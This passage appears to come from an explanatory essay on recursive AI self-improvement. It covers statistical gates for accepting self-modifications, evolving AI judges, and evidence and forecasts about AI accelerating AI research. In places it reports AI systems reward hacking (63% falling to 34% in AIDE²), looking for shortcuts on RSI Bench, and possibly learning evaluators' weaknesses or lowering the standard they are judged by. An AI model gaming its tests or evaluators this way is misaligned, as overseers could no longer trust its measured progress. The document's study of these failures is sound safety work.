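The last row of the table shows a weakness of the algorithm. C was a bad change, and the poor hundred days after it also lowered the average since B. Undoing B was right if B had steered the learner towards C, but otherwise the algorithm discarded a good change. A competitor's release that lowered everyone's reward for a hundred days would have had the same effect. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that each check evaluates each change from only a single experience, and that they cannot say how fast the learner will improve. For the agent with the training recipe, undoing a change would also mean going back to an older model and losing whatever came after.

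### How a reused test misleads

The second approach is to make each acceptance more reliable. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to three causes.

Picking the highest-scoring of several changes can mean picking the luckiest. Suppose the research agent proposes eight changes to its own prompt, none of which makes it better or worse overall, and each gives a different result from the current system on 10% of 2,000 test tasks. Luck then typically moves each measured score by about 0.7 percentage points. If luck affects the eight scores independently, the best will look about 1 point better than the current system on average, and the chance that none looks better is below 1%.

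Repeated testing is another problem. Even with fresh tasks in every round, a gate that wrongly accepts 5% of worthless proposals has only about a 1 in 28,500 chance of rejecting all of them if it tests 200.

Statisticians correct for these two errors by counting the tests. Reusing the same tasks adds an error that this correction misses, because later candidates depend on earlier results. Suppose nine worthless tweaks each looked one standard error better than the current system. If the proposer combines them, the lucky margins add up ninefold but the noise grows only threefold, so the combined candidate looks three standard errors better. A worthless candidate would look that good on fresh tasks about once in 740 attempts, but this result is expected on the old tasks because the proposer chose the tweaks by how they scored there. Any search that builds on whatever scored well will do this,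 whether or not the proposer intends it.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the combined effect in small language models that edited their own prompts and kept any edit that raised their score on the same 40 problems. In one set of runs, no real improvement was available, but the models still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of these edits turned out to be useless on a larger set of fresh problems. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

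### Betting on a candidate, and budgeting for errors

ZayxShawn proposes a gate, also called PACE, to replace the rule "keep it if the score went up". The gate runs the current system and the candidate on the same problems and ignores every problem on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half its current stake on the candidate for each remaining problem, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. It accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss.

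A candidate that is no better than the current system wins at most half of these bets, so on average the stake doesn't grow. A theorem by Jean Ville shows that the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds however often the stake is checked, so the gate can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. When ZayxShawn hid one real improvement among worthless edits, PACE accepted only that improvement in all five runs and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule.

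The 1 in 20 applies to each candidate separately, so errors accumulate over hundreds of candidates. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets one error budget for the whole run. The system can search in any way, but it must then freeze a single candidate and test it on newly drawn data. The *k*-th test may err with probability at most *δ*/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. These limits add up to no more than *δ*, so with *δ* = 0.05 there is at least a 95% chance that the system never accepts a worthless change, however long it runs. The limit is 2.5% for the first test, about 0.05% for the tenth and about 0.0005% for the hundredth.

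This design accepts a change on the basis of a statistical certificate instead of the proof that the Gödel machine requires. The certificate covers only the measured score and may be wrong. Wu and colleagues also keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite, much as Lenat protected part of EURISKO. In one of their simulations, a system that accepted any change that did better in a quick screening test accepted at least one worthless change in about three quarters of 2,000 runs.

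With a shrinking budget, real improvements also fail the test. The certificate needs data that did not influence the choice of candidate, and a system with a single benchmark soon runs out of such data.

### REUSE: counting every possible history

Sun and colleagues designed a gate called REUSE for that situation. In each round, a proposer submits up to *K* candidates, and the gate compares each with the current system on the same fixed set of *n* tasks. The gate then reports to the proposer which candidate it accepted, if any, but no scores or results on individual tasks. The proposer can use its own separate development data without limit.

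The comparison is a paired sign test. Let *M* be the number of tasks on which exactly one of the two systems succeeds, and *n*₊ the number of these on which the candidate succeeds. If the candidate is no better, it has a probability of at most one half of winning each of the *M* tasks. The test calculates the probability that *M* fair coin tosses would give *n*₊ or more heads, and the candidate passes if this probability is below a limit that depends on the error budget.

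That limit can be calculated because the gate doesn't reveal the scores. Before the run starts, one could in principle list every candidate the proposer would ever submit: its first eight proposals, the eight it would submit next if the gate accepted number three, the eight it would submit if the gate accepted none, and so on. Writing this list wouldn't require seeing the test tasks, because they affect the proposer's behaviour only through the gate's decisions. Each comparison on the list is therefore a valid test of a candidate chosen in advance. The only remaining problem is the length of the list, which statisticians know how to correct for.

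After *p* acceptances in the first *t* − 1 rounds, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*) ways to choose the rounds in which they happened and *K*^*p* ways to choose the accepted candidates. Multiplying by the *K* candidates now under test gives the number of comparisons that must share the budget. Each gets

*δ* = *α* / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1)],

where *α* is the error level for the whole run. The factors *t*(*t* + 1) and (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) spread the budget over all possible rounds and numbers of acceptances, so that the total never exceeds *α*.

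For example, suppose there are eight candidates per round and two changes have been accepted before round 10. Those two acceptances could fall in the first nine rounds in 36 ways, and the winners could be chosen in 64 ways, which makes 2,304 possible histories. With eight candidates to test in round 10, there are 18,432 possible comparisons. At an error level of 0.05, the budget for each comparison is 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 18,432), or about 2 in a billion.

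Such a small number might seem to rule out any progress, but the gain a candidate needs grows only with the square root of the budget's logarithm. If the two systems disagree on a share *d* of tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

√(2*d* × ln(2/*δ*) / *n*).

With *d* = 0.1, the required gain is about 4.5 percentage points for 2,000 tasks and 2 points for 10,000. In the smaller test, the candidate has to win roughly 145 of the 200 disagreements. A single test at the usual 5% level would accept it with 113 wins, a gain of 1.3 points. The whole correction divides the permitted error by 24 million, which makes the required gain between three and four times as large.

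If the gate returned scores, the list would be far longer. A test with 2,000 tasks has 2,001 possible scores, so 72 candidates in nine rounds could produce about 10²³⁷ different sets of feedback. By the same formula, a candidate would need to gain more than 20 points, which is impossible if its results differ from the current system's on only 10% of tasks. Detailed written comments, the feedback an agent learns most from, would make the test unreliable even sooner. A developer who wants to give rich feedback can take it from the development data and withhold the final test's scores and comments.

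Some increase in strictness like this seems unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that for a broad class of threshold-based gates, a proposer that sees only the gate's decisions can almost certainly cause a false promotion if the threshold rises too slowly. The proposer collects worthless tweaks that happened to look good on the test by attaching them to small real improvements, so that the gate accepts them. It then combines the tweaks into one candidate.

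### What the false promotions cost

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on a practical task, predicting from maps and measurements whether a patch of forest belongs to a particular type. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that learns to make these predictions. They did 30 runs for each test size and counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain in accuracy on 50,000 other examples that no method used. Gains on those examples are in percentage points.

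| Gate | True gain, 2,000 tasks | Acceptances per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain, 10,000 tasks | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best of each round | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| Keep a pool of the best versions | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 | 6.85 | 59 |
| Each test at the 5% level, as in PACE | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Error budget split equally | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
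| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

With the smaller test, 20.7% of the acceptances in the second row were false, the highest share of any method, and REUSE had none. (A search modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine made 34 false promotions and gained only 3.9 points.)

In the first row, taking the best candidate of each round produced 75 false promotions but the same true gain as REUSE. Most of these false promotions probably did little harm, and a lenient gate also accepts small real gains that a strict one rejects. False promotions would matter more if each acceptance led to an expensive training run, or if the developer used the verdicts as rewards, because the agent would then learn to propose the kinds of change that had passed by luck.

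The methods compared also differ in more than their gates, because only REUSE's proposer refined its drafts on 20,000 development examples before submitting them. This probably explains part of REUSE's large lead over the equally split budget in the smaller test, since several small improvements can pass together when none would pass alone.

It is a single classification task, and a new candidate takes little time to train on it. The guarantee also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of real use and had no influence on the proposer, so it fails if the language model behind the proposer was trained on those tasks. It covers only what the test measures, so REUSE could certify every step in the chain of changes that gains answers that arrive promptly and loses those that arrive late.

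A gate can also limit the share of acceptances that are bad instead of trying to prevent them all. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduces TRUST, which lets the developer set that limit. Each acceptance loosens the standard for later tests. A language model reads the history and assigns more of the error budget to candidates that look promising. If the model judges badly, the system misses improvements, but the limit on bad acceptances still holds.

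Across six combinations of benchmark and model, an average of 46% of the changes the simple rule accepted were not improvements, compared with 3% for TRUST. One version of the statistical Gödel machine accepted only three changes across all its runs, and another accepted none. The final gains again differed less than the error rates, averaging 24.8 points for TRUST, 23.6 for the simple rule and 22.4 for PACE.

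TRUST counts a change as bad only if it loses at least a set amount, which was 10 points in these experiments, so a system could in theory accept many changes that each lose 9 points. Wu and colleagues mention that researchers who studied updates to medical prediction models described this danger in 2021 and called it "bio-creep". Each version is close enough to the last to be approved, but the versions get steadily worse. TRUST's experiments showed no sign of this. TRUST's correction for reused test tasks is also less secure than REUSE's, because the developer has to guess how strong the correction should be.

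### Changes that alter the world

All these gates depend on the test staying relevant as the system changes. But a new version can change how people use it. Suppose a successor handles routine mathematics so well that users start bringing it much harder problems. A test built from the old requests would show a gain, even though users might find that it fails more often than before.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, use the term "Improvement Fidelity" for how well measured gains match real ones when the world responds. If *V* is the test score and *J* the true value of a system in a given world, then

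measured gain = *V*(new) − *V*(old),

real gain = *J*(new, in the world that responds to the new) − *J*(old, in the world that responds to the old).

The test has to match true quality on the changes the system actually proposes, and a test that is excellent on average can still fail to do this. For example, if the true quality of 100 versions rises in equal steps from 0 to 1, and a test ranks them all correctly except that it swaps versions 50 and 51, its average error is only 0.0002. But if the improvement process keeps proposing to replace version 51 with version 50, the test will be wrong every time.

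Wang and colleagues looked for such reversals in simulated games. In 51 of 90 decisions, drawn from two simple forms of poker and a set of games for several players, none of the options that looked best on the test was among the best once the other players had responded. In one poker game, they also varied how long the opponents had to adapt. After the opponents made one adjustment, 2.5% of the apparent improvements made the player worse. After eight adjustments, 51.7% did. Poker opponents try to win, so these figures probably overstate the problem for a system whose users want it to succeed. They are more relevant to a system that faces competitors or attackers.

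A larger test does not help, because all its tasks come from the world as it was before the update. Realistic trials take a lot of resources, so Wang and colleagues suggest running only a few, on the candidates for which the result could change the decision. In a driving simulation, the average loss from choosing the wrong update was 0.0055 with this method, compared with 0.0435 when the trials were spread evenly. The method helped clearly in one poker game but only slightly in the other, and the results for the multi-player games were inconclusive. Each trial also has to last long enough for the world to respond to the update, so the method brings back the problem of late outcomes.

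### Checking whether the judge has moved

A test can also change because the developer updates the judge, or because the judge is part of the system that is improving. Gong and colleagues distinguish this drift in the criteria from the errors of a judge that is biased but does not change.

A developer can detect drift in the judge by keeping the work of old versions and having the current judge score it again. Suppose the original judge gave version 1 a score of 60, and today's judge gives version 5 a score of 75. If today's judge gives version 1's stored work 70, only 5 of the 15 points reflect better work by today's standard, and the other 10 come from the change in judge. To tell which judge is right, the developer also needs work whose quality is known from another source. Re-scoring also does not reveal a fixed bias, because a judge that has always overrated long answers will give the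 old ones the same score as before.

### The Red Queen method: evaluators that evolve

Freezing the judge prevents drift but limits what the system can learn from it. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says in the university's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that a test defines what counts as progress, and so limits how good an agent can become. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the judge improve too. Its search runs in periods called epochs.

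1. During an epoch, one frozen judge scores all the candidates, so that their scores are comparable.
2. Meanwhile the search also produces new judges, and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers. For a judge of mathematical proofs, these are proofs that people have graded.
3. At the end of the epoch, the judge with the best cautious estimate of accuracy on the anchor takes over. The current judge stays if there is a tie.
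4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old judge. It re-scores an old version's stored work only when the search returns to that version.

The epochs grow longer as the search goes on. If each is twice as long as the one before, all the re-scoring together takes at most twice as much work as the original scoring.

The clearest result is in programming, where a coding agent that evolved alongside a code reviewer passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. Both searches also ran the benchmark's own tests, so some of the gain may come from having a reviewer at all rather than from the reviewer's evolution.

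No test exists for the quality of a scientific paper, so a panel of four AI reviewers judged the papers. The panel accepted 40.5% of the evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of the comparison writer's. One of the reviewers came from the same evolutionary search as the writer, but the advantage is almost as large without it. No person reviewed the papers, so the figures show only that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some it had not trained against. In writing proofs, the best evolved agent had a slightly higher average mark than a hand-designed system but earned full marks less often (48% against 55%). Both differences are within the margin of error.

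The method can also correct a known fault in a judge. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers between 1.4 and 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each judge had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later judges for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time. The correction is crude because it treats all of the collected papers as bad, so a later judge would be rewarded for rejecting even an excellent one.

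A fixed evaluator keeps scores comparable, but over time the system may reach a point where the evaluator can no longer tell better versions from worse ones. The system may also learn the evaluator's weaknesses, or change the world so that the evaluator no longer describes it accurately. An evolving evaluator can keep up with the system, but scores from different epochs are no longer comparable, and if the system can influence the standard it is judged by, that standard may fall.

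The anchor is meant to prevent this, so the Red Queen method still depends on a fixed test, which it applies to the judges. That test is open to the same errors as any other. At every checkpoint, the search compares several judges on the same examples and picks the one with the highest score, which may just be the luckiest. Iacob and colleagues show that if each judge's measured accuracy is within *η* of its true accuracy, a replacement can lower the true accuracy by up to 2*η*, or 6 points if *η* is 3 points. A strict gate such as REUSE would be more practical here than for ordinary changes, because a system replaces its judge only a few times in a run, not hundreds of times.

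An anchor also needs enough known answers. There are thousands of graded proofs and reviewed papers. For a judge of training recipes, the anchor would consist of past decisions with measured effects on a full-sized model. With 40 such decisions, the measured accuracy of a judge that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 7 points, so a checkpoint that compared several such judges would often select one that scored well by luck.

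## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research, and what forecasters infer

A good gate can show that a new version beats the old one on some test, but not that the new version is better at producing the next one, which Wen's definition of recursive self-improvement requires. A model can get better at mathematics without getting better at choosing training data, and a company can release stronger models for years at the same pace.

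On a graph of capability against time, the height shows how good the system is, and the slope shows how good the whole process of improving it is, including the people and computers involved. If gains in capability feed back into that process, the curve keeps getting steeper.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

*Darwin Gödel Machine* argues that an agent that scores higher on a coding benchmark should also be better at improving itself, because changing its own code is a coding task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine drops this assumption, because Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's benchmark score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be.

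They borrowed a replacement from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the machine judges an agent by the combined performance of its clade. In the simplest version, this is the number of test problems that the agent and its descendants have solved, divided by the number they have tried. The following figures are invented.

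| Agent | Its own score | Scores of its three children | Score of the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 each | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| B | 25 of 50 | 32 of 50 each | 121 of 200 (60.5%) |

B is the better ancestor, but a gate that compared the two agents' own scores would keep A. To choose a parent for its next change, the search draws a random success rate for each clade from the range that fits the results so far, and picks the agent whose clade has the highest draw. An agent with few descendants has a wide range, so it still has a chance of being picked.

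Wang, Piękos and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a search with access to the true value of this measure could behave as a Gödel machine would. But the true value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so the search has to estimate it from those that do. A coding agent can produce two generations of descendants within hours, but a developer who finishes four full training runs a year would need most of a year to train three direct descendants of one model.

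*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes to their code. This matters most outside programming, where skill at a task, such as reviewing papers, may have little to do with skill at improving an agent's code.

On July 14, 2026, the company Weco AI published what it called the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. In its system, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which does machine-learning research. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), after eight days without human help the inner agent beat one that experts had tuned by hand for two years. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) adds that the outer agent went through seven versions and scored them on a metric hidden from the inner agent. The inner agent's rate of reward hacking fell from 63% to 34%, presumably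 because cheating on the visible score did not make a version more likely to be kept.

This is good evidence that an automated search can improve a research agent much faster than people did, but not that the improvement compounds, which would require comparing later rounds with earlier ones. The outer agent did the rewriting, so all seven versions could have been better researchers without any of them being better at improving agents. According to a summary by AI Agent Store (2026), Weco itself calls this "Level-1" self-improvement. A direct test would use the seventh version as the outer agent in one run and the original version in another, with the same starting agent, computing budget and deadline. If the seventh version got further, it would be better at improving agents.

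### RSI Bench: research on a twelve-hour budget

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, released a broader test in December 2026. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks contributed by about 60 researchers, ranging from selecting training data to building better evaluators. The agent starts from a working baseline and has up to 12 hours of computation on an H100 chip. It can check its progress any number of times, but a hidden test determines the final score.

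The score is how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result the agent closes. On one task the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that reaches 74% has closed (74 − 11) / (100 − 11), or 71%, of the gap. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. On pre-training tasks no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". Besides technical failures, they found that agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts.

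These percentages are hard to interpret, because a perfect result is not always possible. Nobody can predict every next word of a text, so no language model reaches zero loss. Suppose a pre-training task has a baseline loss of 3.0, and the best anyone could do in 12 hours is 2.8. A flawless researcher would close only 0.2 / 3.0, or 6.7%, of the gap to zero loss. The reviewers also accepted only tasks that were still hard for leading models, which lowers the scores further. The announcement gives no human results, so we can't tell whether an expert would score above or below 29.7%. *TasteVal* does have human results, and the best model did better than the humans.

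The change between models is more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 24.9%, and OpenAI released the two within about a month of each other. But even a perfect score would not show that improvement compounds, because the agent's work on a task is never used to build a new version of the agent. Yi and Gosai regard skill at such tasks as a minimum requirement for recursive self-improvement.

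### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees between August 12 and October 29, 2026, to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving them on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

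The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 this score rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

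METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment for the work and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

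The assessment still showed the value of an outside judge. In August Anthropic had said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the best estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

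METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Estimating that share is a credit assignment problem across a whole company rather than one training run. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast.

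It is even harder to tell whether the slope is still rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models in METR's data make that reading hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits quite well. Both this reading and METR's involve only one lasting change of pace, which could be the first year of compounding or a permanent boost from better coding tools.

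### Why feeling faster is weak evidence

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, a far higher figure than METR gave. Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

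METR gives such reports little weight. In May 2026 it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers (METR, 2026).

The best-known example of that research is a randomised trial from the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset of the tasks. Before starting, they expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

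Newer data from METR (2026) no longer show this slowdown. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although neither result was statistically significant. The true gain was probably larger, because many developers did not submit tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. The 2025 trial remains relevant because skilled people misjudged the effect by almost 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong.

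Even so, work can be 12 times as fast while progress is only twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better methods. Suppose compute normally provides 40% of the growth and continues as before. Total growth then doubles only if growth from better methods rises to (2 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 2.7 times its old rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

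Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With experiment compute growing no faster than before, labour must therefore rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the present figure is about 10 times. She is surprised how closely this matches the staff polls, but the match is weak support because both figures are so loose. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If research depended mostly on experiments, so that discovery rose only with the fourth root of labour, the same speed-up would need 16 to 81 times the labour.

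### Time horizons and pretraining loss

METR's most widely cited measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continues, by early 2028 models will complete half of such tasks that take 500 hours, or about three months of work.

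That would not solve the problem of the training recipe, because a time horizon counts hours of work, not waiting. A researcher who chooses a data mix, starts a training run and reads the result three months later may have worked for only a day. On METR's scale this is a short task, although learning to do it well takes years.

For its update, METR also tested models' judgement directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this gap to the difficulty of applying reinforcement learning to such tasks. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

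Pretraining loss needs no judge at all. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. If the model gives the correct token at position *t* a probability *p*ₜ, then over *N* tokens

loss = −(1/*N*) Σₜ ln *p*ₜ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that perplexity is the key to following AI progress, and publishes results for OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13 models' losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. These rates correspond to falls in perplexity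 of about 2% and 14% a year.

It is unclear how much of this to credit to AI. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research and unused computing power at once. The commenter does not claim to know this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing than this one.

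Loss also misses a large part of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss cannot measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same general point, though Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

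The measures also disagree about 2026. OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break, but two indices built from benchmark scores, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, do not. In December, METR's researchers hypothesized that some models make better use of extra output tokens than others, which could hide the break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Epoch AI's metrics also disagreed about whether progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. Three of the four showed an acceleration. The fourth, which did not, came from a benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not been training their models for those conditions.

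### Late feedback in Cotra's 2020 forecast

Forecasters have had to decide how much late feedback slows AI down. Cotra built an answer into a long report that she wrote in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated the computation needed to train an AI that would transform the economy as

*C* = *F* × *H* × *K* · *P*^*α*,

where *F* is the computation the model uses per second of experience, *P* is its number of parameters, and *K* · *P*^*α* is the number of samples it has to learn from. *H* is the "effective horizon length", meaning how many seconds of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. (METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, whereas *H* describes how it learns.)

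The compute needed for training is proportional to *H*. If a model gets useful feedback every second, *H* is 1, but if it has to wait three months, *H* is about 8 million and training takes 8 million times as much compute. Cotra did not know which value was right, so she spread her estimates over horizons from a second to about 30 years. Together with other ways of estimating the compute, this gave a median date of about 2050. Two years later she moved the date to about 2040, partly because she found it more plausible that short-horizon training would be enough.

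Events since then support the change. Developers trained today's models mostly on predicting the next token and on tasks much shorter than a day, yet the models can often complete tasks that take a person more than a day. At least in software, then, models can learn to do long tasks without much feedback on tasks of that length. The formula may still be right about what learning directly from late outcomes would require, and the arithmetic of delay supports it. Models have mostly not had to learn that way because skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones. METR's tests of judgement suggest that skills have carried over less well to judgement.

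Cotra has also recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January 2026 she guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and her guess looked much too low. In her November essay, she writes that if AI's contribution to research keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

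### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

According to the AI Futures Model, whether AI's contribution to AI research compounds depends largely on research taste, meaning the value gained per experiment. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, who had earlier written the scenario *AI 2027*, published this computer model in December 2025. It starts by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the point where AI can do all of a company's coding. Coding then no longer limits research, but computing power still limits the number of experiments, so further acceleration has to come mainly from getting more out of each one.

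One setting specifies how good AI taste is, compared with human researchers, when coding becomes fully automated. Another specifies how fast that taste improves as the inputs to AI progress grow. The rate at which new ideas become harder to find works against this improvement. A simplified version shows how much the balance between these two rates matters. Suppose each doubling of AI capability multiplies taste by *m* and the research needed for the next doubling by *h*. With a constant supply of experiments, each doubling then takes *h*/*m* times as long as the one before. The figures below are again invented.

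| Gain in taste per doubling | Extra research needed for the next | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 8% longer than the last | 14.3 years |
| 50% | 40% | 7% shorter than the last | 7.5 years |
| 100% | 40% | 30% shorter than the last | 3.2 years |

If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, progress keeps accelerating without extra computing power, which the builders call a "taste-only singularity". Nobody has measured the two rates well, and simulations with different plausible values range from an intelligence explosion within months to one that fizzles out. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. His median date for full coding automation was 2032. Cotra thinks METR's assessment of Anthropic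 points to much earlier dates than this group and most other outside researchers have projected.

The model has no separate term for late feedback. It assumes that taste improves along with everything else, and doesn't specify what the AI would learn taste from. If good judgement about slow decisions can come only from slow results, taste will improve more slowly for those decisions, and the forecast dates are too early. The closest thing to a measurement of how fast taste improves is the three-month doubling time on *TasteVal*, but that comes from quick experiments.

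### Where taste might come from, and how to find out

Many forecasters expect models to pick up research taste indirectly, from short tasks and growing general ability. People learn it in a similar way. A senior researcher has finished only a few dozen long projects, far too few to learn from by trial and error alone, and has learned the rest from reading, small experiments and other people's mistakes. Models have read far more than any researcher and can run thousands of small experiments.

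Nathan Lambert expects more friction, and in a 2026 essay calls the present process "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to building their successors but some of the gain is lost in each round. He argues that automated research works best on narrow targets, while a good general model requires trade-offs among many goals. Adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns and doesn't relieve the shortage of computing power. His argument is against an explosion, but it allows for rapid progress. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also thinks people are still better at choosing directions, but does not expect this to stop progress. This fits METR's findings so far, which are that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

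Others doubt that research taste is what limits progress. If a developer can try thousands of changes on small models and keep those that lower the loss or raise benchmark scores, it hardly needs to predict which ones will work. The recent gains at OpenAI and Anthropic came while models were still poor judges of research directions. But progress then depends on what the developer measures. A developer who had relied on loss alone would have seen almost no difference between GPT-4o and o3.

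If models learn taste indirectly, each new generation should be better at predicting the results of slow decisions, even without training for it. Evaluators could test this with decisions whose results arrived after the models' training data ended. If scores rise only once developers train models on such decisions directly, the shortage of late results is still a constraint.

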